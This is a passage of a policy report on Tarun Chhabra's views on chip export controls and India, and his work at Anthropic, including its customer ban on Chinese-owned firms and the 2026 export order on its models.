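Chip leaks make controls less effective, but they can also justify stricter enforcement. They are the best reason in this debate for requiring licenses outside China, and Chhabra's argument comes closest to the AI Diffusion Rule on this point. But leaks do not make it necessary to cap every middle-tier country, and the November 2026 rule singles out five countries instead.

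Efficient models pose a different problem for chip controls. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, drew worldwide attention with a model that came close to the best American ones and had reportedly cost far less to train. Chhabra adopted the argument of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that DeepSeek made controls more important because China already had excellent engineers, power and capital and was held back by hardware. Chhabra also told the senators that Chinese labs make up for their shortage of compute through distillation, or training a model to imitate a stronger one.

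He said that this keeps them "right on our heels", which is hard to reconcile with his own figures. If the United States has far more chips and each one is several times as capable, its lead in models should perhaps be larger. A hardware advantage may take years to show up in models, or Chinese labs may be getting around it through distillation, smuggling and rented compute. Stricter controls could still make sense in either case. But compute may also matter less than Chhabra thinks, which would weaken the main reason for the controls.

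Chhabra usually responds to such doubts by asking where China would be without the controls. He told ChinaTalk that the race would be "much tighter". The question is fair, because no controls could stop all Chinese progress. But nobody can observe what would have happened without them, and Chhabra could give the same answer however close China came to the United States. He offers better evidence in an April 2025 speech by Xi Jinping, who told Communist Party leaders that China lacked "key core technologies" in AI and should "face up to the gap", though Xi did not say that American controls had caused it.

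### Chips for India

Chhabra gave his clearest views on partner countries in *Testimony of Tarun Chhabra* (2026), delivered on February 17 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress. He appeared as a fellow of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. He testified about India, which the AI Diffusion Rule had placed in the middle tier, and called it the "single most important swing state" in the technology competition with China.

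Chhabra favored selling chips to India. A trade framework announced earlier that month included a promise of more trade in AI chips and data center equipment, which he called "a positive step forward". He thought India was unlikely to compete in developing frontier models soon, but saw it as the most important place to prove that AI could serve a very large population. American companies that built there would gain revenue and make their technology the standard in Indian infrastructure. He also supported giving India appropriate access to the chipmaking equipment he wants to withhold from China.

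Chhabra said that in return for advanced technology, the United States should expect India to control its own exports and monitor how buyers use the goods, so that none of the technology leaks to China or another adversary. He called this "a prerequisite for deeper technology sharing". The AI Diffusion Rule's doubled cap was part of a similar bargain, but the rule set a ceiling before any negotiation began, while Chhabra proposed none.

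Chhabra's position also differs from the rule's on where data centers should go. India had just offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they served the world from Indian data centers. Chhabra described this as part of "a significant commercial and strategic opportunity" for the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule was partly meant to stop subsidies from drawing the largest data centers to such countries, so it barred American companies from placing more than 7 percent of their compute in any one of them. Chhabra did not discuss that limit, so his enthusiasm does not prove that he opposed it, but nothing he told the commission supports it.

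The H200 decision made his condition harder to ask of India. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 were six times the doubled cap India could have negotiated, since the rule treats each H200 as roughly equal to an H100. An Indian official could reasonably ask why India should police the resale of chips that Washington was willing to sell directly to Alibaba. The request still makes sense for Blackwell chips, which the United States does not sell to China.

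## What has Chhabra's work at Anthropic involved?

Chhabra joined Anthropic in 2025, between January 20, when the Biden administration ended, and September 4, when he gave his ChinaTalk interview as the company's head of national security policy. Anthropic does not appear to have announced the date. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the company had hired several former Biden staffers before June of that year, which is consistent with Chhabra joining that spring but does not prove it.

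Chhabra's job is to argue for policies in Washington and help national security agencies use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He told ChinaTalk that AI companies have a responsibility to show officials where the technology is going. His example was a demonstration suggesting that a model could repeat the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax for less than fifty cents. He also described work with the National Nuclear Security Administration on classifiers, filters meant to stop people from using AI to develop nuclear weapons.

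### Anthropic's comment on the AI Diffusion Rule

Anthropic submitted its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* to the Commerce Department on April 29, 2025. The company said it "strongly supports" the rule and asked the administration to keep it in force while making any changes. The comment names no author and Chhabra's starting date is not public, so there is no good reason to attribute it to him.

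Anthropic also supported chip controls while Chhabra was still at the White House. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for them in a January 6, 2025 article with Matt Pottinger, which is listed by FDD, a Washington think tank.

The company asked for three changes:

| Subject | What the rule provided | What Anthropic wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-tier countries | A doubled cap for governments that aligned their controls with Washington's | More chips, or a higher tier, for countries with secure data centers; a mandatory agreement before countries at high risk of smuggling could host more than 50,000 chips from US companies |
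| Small-order exemption | About 1,700 H100s per buyer per year | A lower limit, which a committee of four departments would set |
| Enforcement | No funding, which a regulation cannot provide | More money, analysts and monitoring for BIS |

Anthropic justified the second change by warning that smugglers could place repeated orders just under the limit. Because the limit was a yearly total per parent company, a smuggler would have needed several companies with different owners. A smuggler could have used shell companies for this, but the loophole was narrower than Anthropic suggested.

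Anthropic's evidence of smuggling was uneven. A $390 million case that Singaporean prosecutors were pursuing over servers with Nvidia chips was clearly relevant. Another case involved 53,000 chips that went to China through a South Korean company, but they were worth only $12 million, or about $230 each, while an H100 cost more than $23,000 by Anthropic's own figures. Nvidia mocked Anthropic for telling "tall tales" about chips hidden in a fake pregnancy belly or packed with live lobsters. According to the footnotes in Anthropic's comment, the chips packed with lobsters were Nvidia's, but those in the belly were ordinary Intel processors.

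Anthropic also cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese labs' training compute had grown threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold for American labs. The chip controls began in October 2022, so they cannot have caused the start of the slowdown.

In addition to its argument about smuggling, Anthropic argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce to build data centers at home and abroad at the same time, and that without caps, foreign subsidies would draw them overseas. It warned that America might have to rely on data centers in other countries within three to five years. This argument directly defends the country caps, something Chhabra does not appear to have done in public.

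Anthropic continued to argue for chip controls after the rescission. Its July 2025 *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called strict export controls a crucial next step.

### The ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic's terms of service had long barred the use of Claude in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies could get around this by using a subsidiary elsewhere. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic closed that route with the policy set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It now refuses any organization controlled by companies from a restricted region, wherever the organization operates, including any business that such companies directly or indirectly own more than 50 percent of. The ban is part of Anthropic's contract with its customers, and no export control required it.

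Suppose a company in Hangzhou owns 80 percent of a software firm in Singapore whose customer service app runs on Claude. Before the change, the firm could use Claude because Singapore was a permitted location. Afterward it could not, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. If the parent cut its stake to 40 percent, the firm would pass the ownership test, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the parent kept control in some other way. A Chinese citizen working for a German-owned company in Singapore could still use Claude, because the policy concerns who controls the customer, not anyone's nationality.

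Chhabra gave ChinaTalk three reasons for the ban: Chinese companies might use Claude for military or intelligence purposes, build applications on it that compete with American ones around the world, or use it for distillation, which is hard to detect among a large customer's ordinary requests. Anthropic adds in its written policy that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services.

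His host joked that Chhabra's specialty was now persuading companies to make less money. Chhabra replied that the ban was "very much a leadership decision" and consistent with Amodei's known views. Chhabra may well have advised on the ban, but his public role was to explain it.

TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the possible cost of the ban in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic had just said that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, so the loss would be real but affordable. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes the ban as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. That is too broad, since Anthropic already limited sales there and only the ownership test was new.

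The ban does little to stop people who ignore Anthropic's terms of service. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025, the same month it changed those terms, Anthropic had caught Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its coding tool against about 30 organizations. The AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The ban is more likely to affect ordinary businesses that identify themselves and pay their bills. Chhabra acknowledged that it hurts well-intentioned Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers, whom he called victims of the Communist Party's system.

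He also testified that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no other leading developer had done the same. No rival appears to have announced an equivalent ban since. FDD reported in April 2026 that three competing American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had begun working together against Chinese copying of their models. This is narrower than a ban, because a company can look for such copying and still sell to Chinese-owned customers. As long as rivals accept those customers, Anthropic loses the sales and the Singapore firm can switch to another American model. The industry-wide limits that Chhabra asked Congress to consider would solve both problems.

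### Does Anthropic gain from the controls it supports?

Anthropic stands to gain from chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors and may also leave more chips for American buyers. In its comment on the AI Diffusion Rule, the company complained that a shortage of chips was limiting American labs. If the rule had stopped a foreign data center from buying 100,000 chips, Anthropic or one of its suppliers might have bought some of them.

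But the rule would have restricted Anthropic too. The rule's control on model weights applied to developers of large closed models, and its limits on foreign data centers applied to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main compute suppliers. The ownership ban also cost Anthropic sales that its competitors could still make. Anthropic's interest is therefore a good reason to check its evidence closely, but it does not show that the company is insincere or that the controls are a mistake.

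In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a harsher accusation, that Anthropic was using fear to bend regulation to its own advantage (regulatory capture). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* recounts his public clash with the company's leaders. Sacks complained mainly about state AI laws, not chips, and said those laws were hurting startups.

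Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempted smaller developers, that many startups were its customers, and that it had given up revenue by turning away Chinese-owned companies. The exemption is good evidence against the claim about startups, but it doesn't address the suspicion about chip controls, which mainly affect Chinese competitors and foreign buyers.

Sacks also accused Anthropic of hiring the Biden AI team. This is partly true, because Chhabra had held the NSC's top technology post and was not the only Biden official the company hired. Varnham O'Regan reports that the hires aggravated Trump officials working on AI. But by June 2025, Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. That August, Anthropic (2025) announced an advisory council of eleven former senators and senior officials from both parties, including Roy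 Blunt, a Republican. The company also used lobbying firms with ties to each party, and in 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a senior White House official from Trump's first term, to its board.

The council and the search for a Republican came before Sacks's attack, so they were not a response to it. But administration officials were already annoyed by then, and Anthropic may have been trying to repair the relationship. Either way, the hiring record shows whom the company wanted in Washington, but it is not evidence that Chhabra shaped government policy for Anthropic's benefit while he was in office.

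### The move from government

Federal ethics law (sections 207 and 208 of the federal criminal code) let Chhabra join an AI company but limited what he could do before and after the move. Officials may not work on a matter that affects the finances of a company they are negotiating with for a job. After leaving, they may never represent someone else before the government in a specific case they handled personally, such as a contract or a license application. Senior officials must also wait a year before contacting their former agency on someone else's behalf to seek official action. Biden's appointees had pledged to wait two years, but Trump revoked the order behind the pledge on his first day back in office.

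These rules would not normally prevent a former official from discussing a general regulation such as the AI Diffusion Rule, or from testifying to Congress. Chhabra's Senate appearance came less than a year after he left the White House, but the waiting period covers contact with the former agency, not with lawmakers. There is no public evidence that he broke any rules, or that he discussed a job with Anthropic while in government. It is not publicly known how he and the company applied the restrictions.

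Chhabra disclosed his employer both times he testified. The cover of his Senate statement gives his Anthropic title first and his Hoover Institution fellowship second. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) for his testimony on India. Its heading gives only his Hoover title, but its first sentence mentions his Anthropic post. The Hoover Institution's notice of the Senate hearing described him as a Hoover fellow, so someone who saw only that notice could have taken him for an independent scholar.

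Chhabra's double role matters most in his India testimony. He recommended closer technology ties with India after Anthropic had announced, in October 2025, that it would open an office in Bengaluru. Neither his Senate statement nor the commission's biography of him mentions whether he owns Anthropic shares.

### Export controls on Anthropic's own models

On June 12, 2026, BIS ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, citing national security. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company shut both off for everyone late that night. It probably had no quick way to tell which users were American. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation and advises developers to consider whether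 they need to check users' nationality.

The order went further than the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. It restricted use of the models, even over the internet, and it covered foreigners inside the United States as well.

The order was also far broader than the limits on Chinese companies that Chhabra had requested. It treated a British hospital's staff the same way as a Chinese state company's. It gave allied governments a reason to hesitate before depending on American AI.

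After meeting Amodei at the G7 summit, President Trump told Axios that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he no longer considered it a national security threat (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the license requirement in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer (quoted in Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic had added safeguards by then (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*), and it began restoring access the next day. There is no public account of what Chhabra did during those 18 days.

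The dispute also worsened a quarrel inside the administration. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury Department had become too involved in AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Treasury kept its influence and later helped direct BIS's November rule.

A separate conflict affects Chhabra's defense work. In March 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude directly in the department's contracts, and that Anthropic would challenge it in court. The case was still going in October, when former national security officials asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear it, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l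 Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The designation is a procurement measure, not an export control, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to do the military work that Chhabra had described to ChinaTalk as core to the company's mission.

Chhabra appears to have kept his job through all this. Aspen Security Forum listed him as Anthropic's head of national security in July 2026, and there has been no public sign since then that he has left. In August Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as its first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar oversees the company's policy work and government relationships, presumably including Chhabra's work.
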